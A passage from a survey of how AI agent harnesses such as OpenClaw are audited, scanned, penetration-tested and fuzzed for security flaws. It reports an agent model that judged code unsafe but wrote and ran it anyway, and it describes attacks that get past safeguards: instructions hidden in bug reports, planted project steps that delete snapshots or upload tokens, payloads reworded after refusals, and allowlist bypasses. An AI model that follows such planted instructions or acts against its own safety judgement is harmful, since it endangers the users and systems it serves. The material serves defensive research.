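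| Configuration | Recall on the 229 used for writing rules | Recall on the 217 held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep, standard rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL, standard security queries | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

Adding a few dozen specialised rules and queries made a large difference, even though the standard sets already have about 2,815 rules for Semgrep and 104 queries for CodeQL. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard rules are designed to detect mistakes typical of websites, such as a form field that ends up in a database query. They don't treat a function called `sanitizePromptText` as a guard, or a folder name as dangerous when OpenClaw copies it into a prompt.

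Recall barely changed between the two groups of advisories, which is good evidence that the rules were not just fitted to old flaws. But all the advisories come from one program, whose developers tend to reuse function names and habits. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on other agents but have not tested this.

The benchmark may also put the standard CodeQL queries at a disadvantage, because each test contains only the files that the fix changed. A taint query needs the source, the sink and the code between them, so it finds nothing if the source is in a file that the fix didn't change. ClawAudit's rules mostly examine one function at a time, so the missing files affect them much less.

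CodeQL has also changed since the test, which used a version from December 2025. CodeQL 2.26.0, announced by GitHub in July 2026, added a query for system prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript. According to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, the query reports untrusted user input that flows into a model's system prompt. It does not cover the route from the model's reply to a command.

### Thousands of findings in the current code

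Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on all of OpenClaw as it stood on 5 June 2026. Outside test files, Semgrep with ClawAudit reported 3,473 findings, and CodeQL with ClawAudit 3,756. The researchers checked 25 findings from each, and 3 of each 25 were correct (12%).

The 12% figure may be too high. A finding counted as correct if the code matched the flaw that the rule described, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The sample also drew on many rules, and those that fire most often produced no correct findings in it, so the share among all findings is probably lower. But one person labelled only 50 findings, so the true figure could be higher or lower. At ten minutes per finding, an auditor would need about 580 hours to check the full Semgrep list.

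The false alarms had two main causes. Variables with suspicious names often held trusted values, such as settings chosen by the operator, and the check was often in a helper function in another file, where the rule could not detect it. A developer who puts a check in one shared function, which is generally good practice, may therefore cause more false alarms than one who copies it everywhere.

The six correct findings came from six different rules, all narrow. One flags folder checks that compare only the beginning of a path, and another flags a sandbox that is off by default. Three of the broadest rules, which flag joined paths, file writes and unlimited parsing of data, produced nothing useful in the sample. An auditor with limited time would do better to start with the narrow rules.

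Of the 104 standard CodeQL queries, 21 did not finish within four hours each on all 16,433 of OpenClaw's JavaScript and TypeScript files, even on a machine with 64 processor cores. They included the queries for command injection and for requests to addresses an attacker chooses, two of the flaws that matter most in an agent. These queries trace data through the whole program, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent has more and longer data paths than the websites GitHub designed the queries for. They don't claim that the queries would fail on other programs. ClawAudit's queries finished in seconds or minutes because they do much less tracing.

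### Why a hit anywhere in the file counts

A tool can have a recall of 75% and a precision of 12% if it raises many alarms, most of them false. But the way Zhang and colleagues counted detections also inflated the recall figure, because they credited a rule set with finding a flaw if it reported anything in any file that the repair had changed.

Suppose a repair adds a missing login check to a file of 600 lines. If ClawAudit flags a harmless file write 400 lines away, the flaw counts as found. An auditor checking that alarm would see that the write was safe and move on without noticing the missing check.

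If each of Semgrep's 3,473 alarms on the full program were in a different file, about 21% of OpenClaw's files would contain one. If a repair changed three typical files, there would then be about an even chance that at least one contained an unrelated alarm. The alarms actually cluster in fewer files, which lowers the chance, but files that need security repairs probably contain more risky operations than average, which raises it.

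The same counting rule applies to the standard queries, but it helps a noisy rule set more. On the full program, the 83 standard CodeQL queries that finished produced 216 findings. Adding ClawAudit multiplied the number of findings by about 17 and the number of held-out advisories detected by about five.

Zhang and colleagues counted detections by file because a repair often moves code into a new function or adds a check some distance from the dangerous line. Requiring an exact match would therefore reject many correct findings. Counting by file can also miss a detection when the underlying mistake is in a file that the repair didn't touch. They describe the method as suitable for comparing rule sets. The 75% figure is too high as an estimate of how many flaws an auditor would find, though nobody has measured by how much.

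### Missing checks and missing list entries

Static analysis rules can recognise some flaws by a pattern in the code. A clear example is code that follows symbolic links without checking where they lead, which a rule can recognise because the program opens a file without calling a function such as `realpath`. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of the 15 OpenClaw advisories of this kind, and CodeQL's detected 3. With ClawAudit, each tool detected 13.

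An incomplete denylist has no such shape, as a simplified version of OpenClaw's `sort` flaw shows. The option `--compress-program` makes `sort` run another program, so the agent refuses it:

```python
if option in {"--compress-program"}:
    refuse()
```

The code is valid, and the check is in the right place and always runs, but its list omits `--compress-prog`, a shortened form that `sort` also accepts. The file doesn't show that `sort` accepts this form, so an analyser would need a separate description of what the list should contain. The same is true of OpenClaw's outdated list of settings that the model must not change.

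ClawAudit nevertheless scored 6 of 16 on incomplete denylists with Semgrep and 8 of 16 with CodeQL. If the vulnerable code looks the same as correct code, as Zhang and colleagues say, many of these detections were probably alarms about something else in the same file. This suggests that unrelated alarms contributed noticeably to the overall recall, though 16 cases give only a rough indication.

Static analysis can find some authorisation flaws more easily than others. If every function that handles a request should call `requireAdmin`, a query can find the ones that don't. A rule that users may open only their own conversations is harder to check, because the code may contain a login check and still break the rule. Zhang and colleagues propose deriving such policies from past repairs and from how the rest of the program behaves, then checking each function against them.

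### Agent Audit and its small benchmark

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser for agents written in Python. In a test on 22 code samples containing 42 known flaws, it found 40 of the flaws and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a security analyser for Python, found 11, and neither raised any false alarms.

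Agent Audit combines taint tracking with searches for exposed passwords and risky MCP settings. It treats the arguments of tool functions as tainted, which fits the idea that attackers can influence model output. It gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the code appears to sanitise the value, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20, and it hides findings below 0.30.

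These numbers could hide a real flaw. One check that lowers the score is `isinstance`, which tests a value's type. Suppose a tool confirms that its argument is a string and then passes it to a shell. The check wouldn't block a harmful command, which is also a string, but it would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.18, before any other adjustment, and the finding would disappear from the report.

The benchmark may make Agent Audit look better than it is. The same group built both, and it does not describe setting aside flaws that it hadn't seen while writing the rules. More than half of the 42 flaws are exposed credentials or unsafe MCP settings. Semgrep found only one of these 22, because it isn't designed to look for most of them. Of the 19 flaws that involve injection or running code, Agent Audit found all 19, Bandit 11 and Semgrep 9, which is still a clear lead but about twofold rather than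 fourfold.

The samples also contain little code that could trigger false alarms. A tool that raised one false alarm per thousand lines might raise almost none on a handful of short files and 500 on an agent with half a million lines. ClawAudit's precision was low partly because it analyzed a complete program.

The two tools' scores are not comparable, although Agent Audit's test was stricter in one respect, since a finding had to match the flaw's line as well as its file. Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function and applies only simple text patterns to TypeScript, the language OpenClaw is written in.

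*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers from papers published up to the end of 2024. It found that researchers usually tested their tools on custom benchmarks too small to assess them reliably, and that the flaws the tools detected were rarely exploitable.

### Tracking data through a model

Ordinary taint tracking can follow the text of a README into the call that sends the prompt, but it stops there because no source code describes how the model turns the prompt into a reply. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that the model may summarise or translate an attacker's text, or use it only to decide which tool to call next, so the resulting command need not contain any of the attacker's words.

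Early research mostly avoided this problem by tracing calls instead of data. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) introduced LLMSmith, which searches a framework for chains of calls from a function offered to developers to one that runs code. In LangChain, for example, it traced a function for answering questions about a table to Python's `exec`, which runs whatever code the model has written. LLMSmith extracted 51 chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with 13.7% false positives. Liu and colleagues confirmed 20 vulnerabilities, 13 of which received CVE numbers.

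That false-positive rate is far lower than ClawAudit's, probably because LLMSmith's task was easier. These frameworks ran code written by the model as a feature, often with no guard. In a current agent, the path from the model to the shell is intentional and usually has guards, so an auditor needs to know whether those guards work.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's reply as the source and checks whether it reaches any of 236 functions that run code, open files, query databases or contact other computers. It finds the reply by recognising the interfaces of model providers and libraries such as LiteLLM, and uses a language model to identify wrappers that developers wrote around them. It found 27 of 35 known flaws in Python projects. LLMSmith found 17 of the 35 and could not analyse 13.

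Across 4,772 popular repositories, tracking alone still produced 168 false alarms alongside 95 correct findings. He et al. then had a language model check whether an attacker could influence the prompt and whether the guards along the path were adequate. This cut the false alarms to 36 but also reduced the correct findings to 78. They reported 40 problems to developers, who confirmed 7.

One of their examples repeats the mistake in `read_file`. The coding agent gpt-engineer put `/tmp/repo/` in front of each path that the model supplied, to confine edits to that folder, but did not resolve the resulting path. A path such as `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt` therefore started with the right folder but led outside it. In another example, a component for ComfyUI, a visual workflow program, checked Python code from the model against a list of forbidden functions. The list contained `open` but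 not `io.FileIO`, which also opens files. Taint tracking can't identify the entry missing from a denylist, but it can show that a denylist is the only safeguard on code passed from the model to `exec`.

A more ambitious approach is to predict which parts of a prompt influence the model's output. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, collected 8,119 examples, each pairing a value that a program inserts into a prompt with the model's output. They used 25 labels to describe what happened to each value, such as copied, translated, reduced to a yes or no, or ignored. About 93% of the values had some influence on the output. Their tool, PRISM, treats the remaining 7% as unable to reach any later operation.

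On 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous operation, PRISM reached 72.5% precision and 93.6% recall. Assuming that every value reached every operation gave 31.2% precision and 100% recall. The labels can explain only a small part of the gain in precision, because they exclude so few values. Most of it must come from PRISM's other step, in which a language model reads the code and judges whether the reply reaches the operation at all.

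Relying on the labels for security is also risky. PRISM treats a value as harmless if the model ignored it or refused to act on it in a recorded run, but an attacker can reword the text and try again. Xu and colleagues report perfect results on six OpenClaw flaws, each tested before and after its repair. One was the BusyBox flaw, in which a single approval covered any later command run through the same shell. PRISM classified the repaired version as safe because the model refused the request. But the repair changed how OpenClaw matches commands to approvals, so the model's refusal doesn't show whether the repair works.

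For an audit of the harness, it is safer to assume that any text in the prompt can influence any part of the reply, as TaintP2X does when it starts from the model's output. This loses some precision, but it doesn't depend on how a particular model behaved in a test.

### Dangerous operations that are not flaws

Agent code contains many operations that would look alarming in other software. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) scanned 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 places where the code does something sensitive, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting a network address. The scan took 51 minutes on a laptop. Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, also checks whether a value from outside may reach each operation and whether a guard is visible nearby.

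AgentSecGraph found a possible route from outside data for 41% of the operations and a possible guard for 13%. Some of the other 87% may also be guarded, because the tool mostly searches nearby code and a shared guard may be in another file. It found a possible route for 84% of file writes but for fewer than 2% of browser actions, probably more because browser actions are hard to trace than because they are safe.

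Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. Twenty were adequately protected under the conditions tested, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was awaiting discussion with the developers. These were selected cases, so the 1-in-22 rate can't be generalised to all dangerous operations. But they do show why a count of dangerous calls is a poor measure of an agent's security, since a harness with 500 guarded file operations could easily be safer than one with a single unguarded shell.

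One way to shorten the list is to discard code that outside data cannot reach. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) does this before a language model reviews anything. The tool finds the functions that accept outside input, such as web request handlers, and follows calls from there. This reduced 15,232 functions to 390 in the encryption library OpenSSL, and 18,500 to 994 in the monitoring program Grafana.

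The same filter could give a first estimate of how much of an agent's code is reachable, which the source-code comparisons of harnesses did not include. But a harness often looks up a tool by the name in the model's reply, so no ordinary call in the source leads to the tool's function. Unless the auditor adds every tool to the list of starting points, the filter could discard the code that an attacker is most likely to reach.

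## Audits and tests on running agents

ClawAudit's rules raised many false alarms because they could not follow a check into another file. A human auditor can follow the check and judge whether it makes sense. Testers can also start the agent, give it hostile input and watch what it does. Language models now do much of the searching in both audits and tests.

### The Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw

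In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched a programme to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. AI models search for flaws, and security engineers review the findings (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). The first week led to 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

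Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw: 2 high-severity, 16 medium and 6 low. These figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's account. OpenClaw's developers fixed every finding that called for a change, in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

The absence of critical flaws is mildly encouraging, given how many critical advisories the project published earlier in the year. But the sponsor was not neutral. OpenClaw's founder joined OpenAI in February, and OpenAI supports the project, as Fort notes in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*.

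Code that has already been scrutinised can also contain undiscovered flaws. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, the maintainer of another project says the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. That project had commissioned an audit the year before and had since received many reports from people running AI tools on its code.

One of several recurring mistakes in OpenClaw was that permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next. Suppose Ana lets her colleague Ben ask her agent about her calendar but not run commands. Ben asks for a weekly summary, and the agent creates a scheduled job to write it. If the job has no record that Ben requested it, it may run with Ana's permissions. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation could then cause the agent to run a shell command.

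OpenClaw also had more than one internal name for the same thing. If a user blocks a tool under the name `exec` but another part of the program uses the name `shell` for it, the block may have no effect there. Developers can prevent this by converting every name to one standard form before any check.

Other checks examined something different from what the program went on to use, much like a folder check that ignores links. The audit also found that access could outlast its revocation in long-running tasks. A simplified version of that mistake might look like this:

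```python
def run_task(user, steps):
    if not is_allowed(user):
        raise PermissionError(user)
    for step in steps:
        step.run()
```

If Ana removes Ben's access while the loop is running, his remaining steps still go ahead. The repair is to check before each step:

```python
def run_task(user, steps):
    for step in steps:
        if not is_allowed(user):
            raise PermissionError(user)
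        step.run()
```

A command that is already running would still finish, so the harness may also need a way to stop it. A static rule that looks for functions with no permission check would accept both versions, because both contain a check. An auditor has to know that tasks can last for hours and that permissions can change during a task to see the problem.

### AI systems that search for flaws

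Two other companies have published results from their own AI systems, so both had a reason to present those systems favorably.

Fort is a co-founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In February 2026, he reported that AISLE had found 15 of the 73 flaws that OpenClaw had disclosed by then, more than any other contributor. One was of critical severity, nine were high and five were moderate.

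The critical flaw was in an extension that lets people telephone the agent. It compared the caller's number with an allowlist but required only the end of the number to match, and it accepted callers with no number at all. A check with both faults could be as short as this:

```python
def caller_allowed(caller, allowlist):
    return any(number.endswith(caller) for number in allowlist)
```

When a caller withholds their number, `caller` is empty, and because every string ends with the empty string, the check matches the first entry in the list. The caller could then speak to the agent and use its tools. Python's `endswith` behaves as documented, and the flaw is easy to miss unless a reviewer considers an empty `caller`.

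Fort observes that most of the 15 flaws were different ways of failing to verify that the caller had permission. Fort lists one of them, the display-name flaw in Nextcloud Talk, as high severity, but the public OSV record lists it as critical, so a count by severity depends on the source.

The 21% is a share of OpenClaw's advisories and doesn't measure recall. Nobody knows how many flaws OpenClaw contained, and a system may get no credit for finding a flaw that someone else has already reported. The share also depends on the date, since the same 15 flaws would have been 8% of the 190 advisories OpenClaw had by 25 February. Fort doesn't report how many false alarms AISLE's staff had to discard, so readers can't estimate precision or the labour involved.

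In *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), the Chinese security company 360's Vulnerability Research Institute lists 23 flaws that its AI agent found, 4 in OpenClaw and 19 in ten related products. Two were of critical severity, ten high and eleven medium.

Nanobot had seven of the 23, the most of any product, though it is far smaller than OpenClaw. Researchers had already searched OpenClaw much more heavily, so 360 may have had more left to find in nanobot.

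One OpenClaw flaw was that the program recorded a user's approval of a script but didn't check whether the contents had since changed. An attacker who could edit the file could wait for approval and then replace the code. Storing a cryptographic hash of the approved contents and checking the script against that hash just before it runs would reveal the change. Codex's review of hooks had a similar gap.

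Products built on OpenClaw can also inherit its flaws. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute examined five typical ones and found that they commonly added features around an OpenClaw core. The latest version of one business product still bundled a copy of OpenClaw with a known authentication flaw. After one program logged in from a private network address, OpenClaw let any later web request from that address use part of its interface. An attacker could also forge the header in which a proxy server reports a visitor's address.

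Someone who searches only that company's own code would miss this flaw. Users can't fix it by updating a separate copy of OpenClaw, so they have to wait for the company to include the repaired version in its product.

### Penetration tests of two proprietary agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. They wanted to know whether proprietary agents, which usually go through stricter review, avoid the weaknesses of open-source ones, and found that the two they tested did not.

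The first was an assistant that fixes bugs in GitHub projects. On a public project, a stranger can write the bug report. When the project's owner tags a report, the assistant copies the project, reads the report and its comments, and proposes a fix, which the owner can accept or reject.

The assistant often treated the report as correct when it conflicted with the code, and might do so even when the program could not have produced the error described. A stranger could therefore invent an error and instruct the assistant to change its copy of the project to match. Those changes then influenced the repair it proposed.

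The owner might not notice the instruction because the testers placed it inside a link with no visible text. It did not appear on the formatted page, but the assistant read it in the raw text. The assistant was also open to the public and gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own project before trying someone else's.

The testers also used a bug report to gain access to the computer that ran the assistant. The assistant's terminal tool permitted only listed commands, which the developers had chosen because the assistant often used them in benchmarks. Some of these commands have little-known features that start other programs. Once a command matched the permitted list, the tool also didn't check it against the list of forbidden commands. OpenClaw's allowlist failed in much the same way.

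Reading the code could have revealed the faulty allowlist, but testing the running system also showed what an attacker would gain from it. The testers opened a connection from the assistant's container to an outside server, which let them keep sending commands. The container could reach internal cloud storage that held copies of other projects using the assistant. One bug report could therefore have exposed code from projects the attacker had no right to read.

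The second product let customers build their own agents, including tools written in Python. The product was meant to run customers' code, so Eykholt and colleagues concentrated on what that code could reach. The container it ran in did not restrict outgoing connections. The container also held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and some files remained after a session ended, which could have exposed one customer's data to another.

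The model provided little protection. When the testers asked for code that would connect to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run their tools directly, without going through the model. Testers who used only the agent's chat window would have missed that page.

When the testers later asked the developers what protections they had relied on, the GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tags a report consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent", much as Anthropic says of trusted folders. The developers had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the suspicious activity came from a trusted internal service.

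Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are in proprietary agents. The testers also had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, which they say made the work faster but wasn't essential. A current model might resist the hidden instruction more often than the 2025 models did, but that wouldn't affect the debugging page or the files left in the container.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code in February 2026 and noticed a problem that may not count as a bug. OpenClaw applies permissions globally and to individual agents, sessions and tools, with complicated rules about which one takes priority. A user can write a valid policy that permits more than they intended. An automatic check of the settings may accept it, because the software has no record of what the user meant.

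### Asking an agent for its tools

Someone testing an agent from outside first has to learn what it can do. An open-source agent's code lists its built-in tools, but users may have connected MCP servers that add others. A simple approach is to ask the agent which tools it has.

Samson (2025), in *Interrogators*, automated the questioning of agents with a program called Agent Interrogator. It uses a language model to generate questions about the target's general abilities, then about the tools that provide each one. Samson tried it on three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent: one with two tools, one with Gmail tools added through an MCP server, and one with no tools. Each test had 20 runs.

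Agent Interrogator found each of the two banking tools in 19 runs. It never reported a tool on the version without tools. With the Gmail tools added, it found the first nine tools in every run but became less reliable further down the list. It found the tool for replying to an email in only 9 of 20 runs.

Samson attributes the missing tools to a limit of five rounds of questions, chosen for the test. Raising the limit or repeating the interview would help. If each run had an independent 45% chance of finding the reply tool, six runs would find it at least once about 97% of the time. Raising the limit might be more efficient than repeating the interview, and would work better for an agent with a hundred tools.

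The target was easy because its developers built it for security practice. A commercial agent may refuse to describe its tools or give a wrong answer. Tool names also give little information about what the tools can access. An interview might reveal a tool called `read_file`, but the tester would still have to request `../.ssh/id_ed25519` to learn whether a guard blocks the request. Agent Interrogator doesn't question other agents that the target can call, so its list omits their tools.

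### Fuzzing agents with generated prompts

Fuzzing means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs. A conventional fuzzer might send damaged image files to a photo viewer until it crashes. For an agent, the inputs are often requests in ordinary language. A successful attack rarely crashes the agent, so the fuzzer needs another way to detect harm.

*AgentVigil* (2025) describes a fuzzer that tests whether an agent follows planted instructions, without needing its source code. The fuzzer starts with a collection of prompt injections, alters them, and devotes more of its attempts to the promising ones. The results may change when the developer switches to another model, even if the harness stays the same.

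Other fuzzers use the harness's source code to guide their search for flaws in it. This is usually called "greybox" fuzzing, because the tester can see part of how the program works. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, which generates prompts intended to reach sensitive operations in an agent's code. The flaws it found have received 23 CVE numbers.

A path can also run through several tools. Suppose Ana asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. It searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they run a stranger's program. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, look for such sequences in four steps:

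1. They search the code of each tool for dangerous functions, such as one that runs a command, and keep the tools whose arguments can influence that function.
2. They work backwards to find other tools that could supply the argument, either directly or through a saved file or database record.
3. They write a prompt that should lead the agent to call those tools in order. If the agent does something else, they compare its actual calls with the plan and revise the prompt.
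4. They add a harmful test value and check for its effect, such as a command that actually ran. If the model refuses, they change the form of the value and try again.

ChainFuzzer (Wu and colleagues) tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools in total and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Of those flaws, 302 (83%) required more than one tool, so testing the tools one at a time would have missed them. Rapid7 had warned of the same risk, but ChainFuzzer shows agents carrying out the whole sequence of tool calls.

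The third step, revising the prompts, raised the share of sequences the agents could carry out from 27% to 95%. The fourth, changing the test values, raised the share that had the harmful effect from 18% to 89%. A tester who gave up at the first refusal would therefore have missed most of the weaknesses in the code behind the model.

The 365 flaws don't all matter to every user. ChainFuzzer plants some of its test values in outside content and puts others in the user's own request. Flaws triggered by the user's request are a serious threat on a company's server, where a user may be hostile, but they matter less on Ana's laptop, where she is the user and can already run commands. Several flaws may end at the same tool, where a single guard could stop them all.

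Fuzzing can also reveal denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker make a system unusable. ClawAudit's rules don't cover these flaws. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, a fuzzer that generates prompts meant to make an agent use up its resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents.

### Known flaws in other people's code

Agents rely on libraries for tasks such as fetching web pages and converting documents, and these libraries have flaws. A scanner can check the installed versions against a database of known vulnerabilities in seconds, but it can't show whether the agent ever uses the faulty part of a library or whether using it causes harm.

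*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents OSCAR, a tool that investigates how a library vulnerability affects an agent. OSCAR runs the agent with the vulnerable version of the library and again with the fixed version, keeping the task, input and settings the same. It records the files, network connections, tool results and text sent to the model in each run, then looks for differences.

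Suppose an MCP tool has a path traversal flaw and receives the path `../private/canary.txt`. The vulnerable version opens the file, while the fixed version rejects the path. Two versions of a library may also differ in many harmless ways, so OSCAR uses the advisory and the patch to identify which behaviour the developers meant to remove. OSCAR then traces the file's contents to see whether they reach the model.

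In a preliminary study, Ji and colleagues examined 52 cases from 49 open-source projects that serve as MCP servers, agent tools or parts of them. In 51 cases, the flaw had a real effect on security while the agent ran. They then traced how far each effect travelled:

| Furthest point the effect reached | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The text that the model received | 32 |
| The tool's result, but not the model | 15 |
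| The computer or an outside service, with no trace in the tool's result | 4 |

The result of 51 out of 52 shows that these agents rarely neutralised a flaw once it was triggered. It is not an estimate of how often ordinary use would trigger the flaws, because the researchers built the inputs to do so. In the middle group, the harness had removed the relevant text or lost it when converting an image or attachment.

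An effect can be just as serious when the model never sees it. In one test, Qwen-Agent saved a screenshot outside the permitted folder because of a flaw in a phone-control tool. The tool's result didn't mention this, so neither the model nor a user reading the conversation could have noticed.

Ji and colleagues measured OSCAR's accuracy on 50 separate cases, of which 28 had a real effect and 22 did not. They compared it with AgentFuzz, MCP-BiFlow (which traces data through MCP servers), and a method that only checked whether the agent's tools could reach the vulnerable code.

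| Method | Real effects found, out of 28 | False alarms, out of 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable code | 28 | 16 |
| AgentFuzz | 23 | 1 |
| MCP-BiFlow | 18 | 3 |
| OSCAR | 27 | 1 |

OSCAR's precision and recall were both 96.4%, and it correctly identified the furthest point for 24 of the 28 real effects. Checking for reachable code found all 28 but wrongly flagged 16 of the 22 harmless cases, mostly because the input didn't meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. AgentFuzz missed five flaws that changed a file or other stored data without producing a signal it can detect.

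The comparison favours OSCAR somewhat, because it receives the advisory and the fixed version, whereas AgentFuzz is designed to find flaws that nobody has reported yet. When Ji and colleagues removed the run with the fixed version, OSCAR's false alarms rose from one to five. They also built the test set, which contains only 28 real effects, so each missed effect lowers recall by almost four percentage points.

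Ji and colleagues then examined five harnesses, including OpenCode and goose. A scanner found 117 vulnerable package versions in their dependencies, covering 303 CVE numbers. From these, the researchers kept 25 cases in which normal use of the agent could reach a flaw, and OSCAR confirmed a real effect in nine.

The nine involve only five different flaws, because several harnesses use the same components. One of these components is Requests, a popular Python library for contacting websites. A vulnerable version could send a saved login for one site to another. In OpenCode, the login then appeared in the tool's result and in the next request to the model. Neither happened with the fixed version.

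The other 16 instances may still be dangerous. For each, OSCAR either found no effect with the input it had or lacked the evidence to connect an effect to the flaw, and another input might give a different result. Updating a library is often easier than proving that an old version is harmless, so OSCAR is more useful when an update would break something or when a developer has to decide which of 303 CVEs to address first.

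### What each method finds, misses and costs

The methods differ most in what they need to start. A scan needs only source code, while a penetration test needs a working copy of the system and people who know how to attack it.

| Method | Finds well | Tends to miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based scan | Missing checks that follow a pattern | Checks that exist but apply the wrong rule | Sorting false alarms |
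| Code audit by experts or AI | Mistakes that span several files or steps | Weaknesses in how a company has set up the agent | Expert review |
| Penetration test | What an attacker can reach after the first flaw | Paths the testers don't try | Skilled testers and an isolated copy |
| Questioning the agent | Tools added after installation | Tools late in a long list, and each tool's limits | Repeated interviews |
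| Fuzzing | Paths through several tools, with an example that works | Harm that the fuzzer has no check for | Model use and computing time |
| Paired runs (OSCAR) | Effects of a known flaw in a library | Flaws nobody has reported | A fixed version and a suitable input |

ChainFuzzer found 3.02 flaws per million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), or one for about every 330,000 tokens. Such figures are rarely published. The tokens used to find each flaw cost little, but that cost excludes the time people spend confirming and repairing it.

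Handling vulnerability reports takes OpenClaw's maintainers a lot of time. OpenClaw describes invalid reports that amount to "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution). The project's founder writes that responding to an advisory used to mean stopping all other work, which is impossible with fifteen reports a day. A fuzzer that supplies a working example saves maintainers some of this effort, but they must still decide whether the example crosses a boundary that the project promises to protect.

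Different AI systems also find different flaws. In a September 2026 headline on its website, AISLE reported six flaws in the download tool curl after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE is again promoting its own product, but the report suggests that a clean result from one system is weak evidence that no flaws remain.

If two teams search the same version independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 24 flaws and the other 20, with 8 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its 20 may be about a third of the total, which would then be around 60. Together the teams found 36, so about 24 would remain undiscovered.

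The published searches of OpenClaw can't be used for this calculation. AISLE, 360 and Trail of Bits worked months apart, and the developers fixed flaws in between, so a later team could not find what an earlier one had already reported. Even if the teams had searched the same version of the code, the estimate would probably be too low, because they would all tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones.

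## Controlled tests of security settings

Audits and fuzzers look for mistakes in a harness, but users also need to know how well an agent's security settings work and how much legitimate work each setting blocks. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both by running coding agents on the same tasks with a setting on and off. The researchers first surveyed 40 harnesses to find out which settings exist.

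### Ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses

Zhu and colleagues sorted the settings into ten mechanisms. They did not count sandboxes separately, but classified each one by the restrictions it enforces.

| Mechanism | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic approval | Skips some or all requests for the user's permission |
| Network isolation | Blocks network access, sometimes with exceptions for listed domains |
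| Command allowlist | Lets listed commands run and refuses or asks about the rest |
| Command denylist | Blocks commands known to be dangerous |
| MCP permissions | Limits which MCP servers and tools the agent may use |
| Injection filtering | Marks, detects or removes planted instructions in files, web pages and tool results |
| Path limits | Restricts reading or writing to certain folders |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes |
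| Audit logging | Records actions for later review |
| Project trust | Decides whether to load a project's own settings and instructions |

Two researchers and three language models independently rated each of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, using documentation and any available source code. The majority rating was used, and the researchers settled the 18 combinations that had no majority. The mechanism was confirmed to be present in 205 combinations and absent in 83, and the other 112 remained unresolved.

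Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off by default, but 26 of those are automatic approval, which is safer left off. Among the nine types of protective mechanism, 83 of 175 (47%) are off by default. Read-only mode accounts for 30 of those 83, which makes sense because a coding agent usually has to edit files. MCP permissions are on by default in 22 of the 29 harnesses confirmed to have them.

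The unresolved cases make up 53% of the combinations for closed-source products, compared with 16% for the open-source group. The open-source group includes Claude Code, whose code Zhu and colleagues read from an unofficial mirror. They confirmed injection filtering in only four harnesses and could not determine whether any of the 13 closed-source products had it.

### Separate checks for useful work and harm

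The experiment used 23 coding tasks, with two to four for each mechanism except audit logging, which records attacks but does not stop them. In one task, the user asks the agent to make a job scheduler wait longer between failed attempts and then do some maintenance and release steps. Project documents describe additional steps as required, including clearing the job queue, uploading an access token and deleting recovery snapshots, but the agent can complete the user's request without them.

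Nine checks on this task test for the work the user asked for, and five test for the effects the attacker wanted. The checks examine files, databases and records of what other servers received, so the agent's account of its actions doesn't affect the result.

An agent can do both the user's work and the attacker's, so a test needs separate checks for each. *SecPO* (2026), a study of training models to resist prompt injection, found that the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks. A user who looked only at the finished work might not have suspected an attack.

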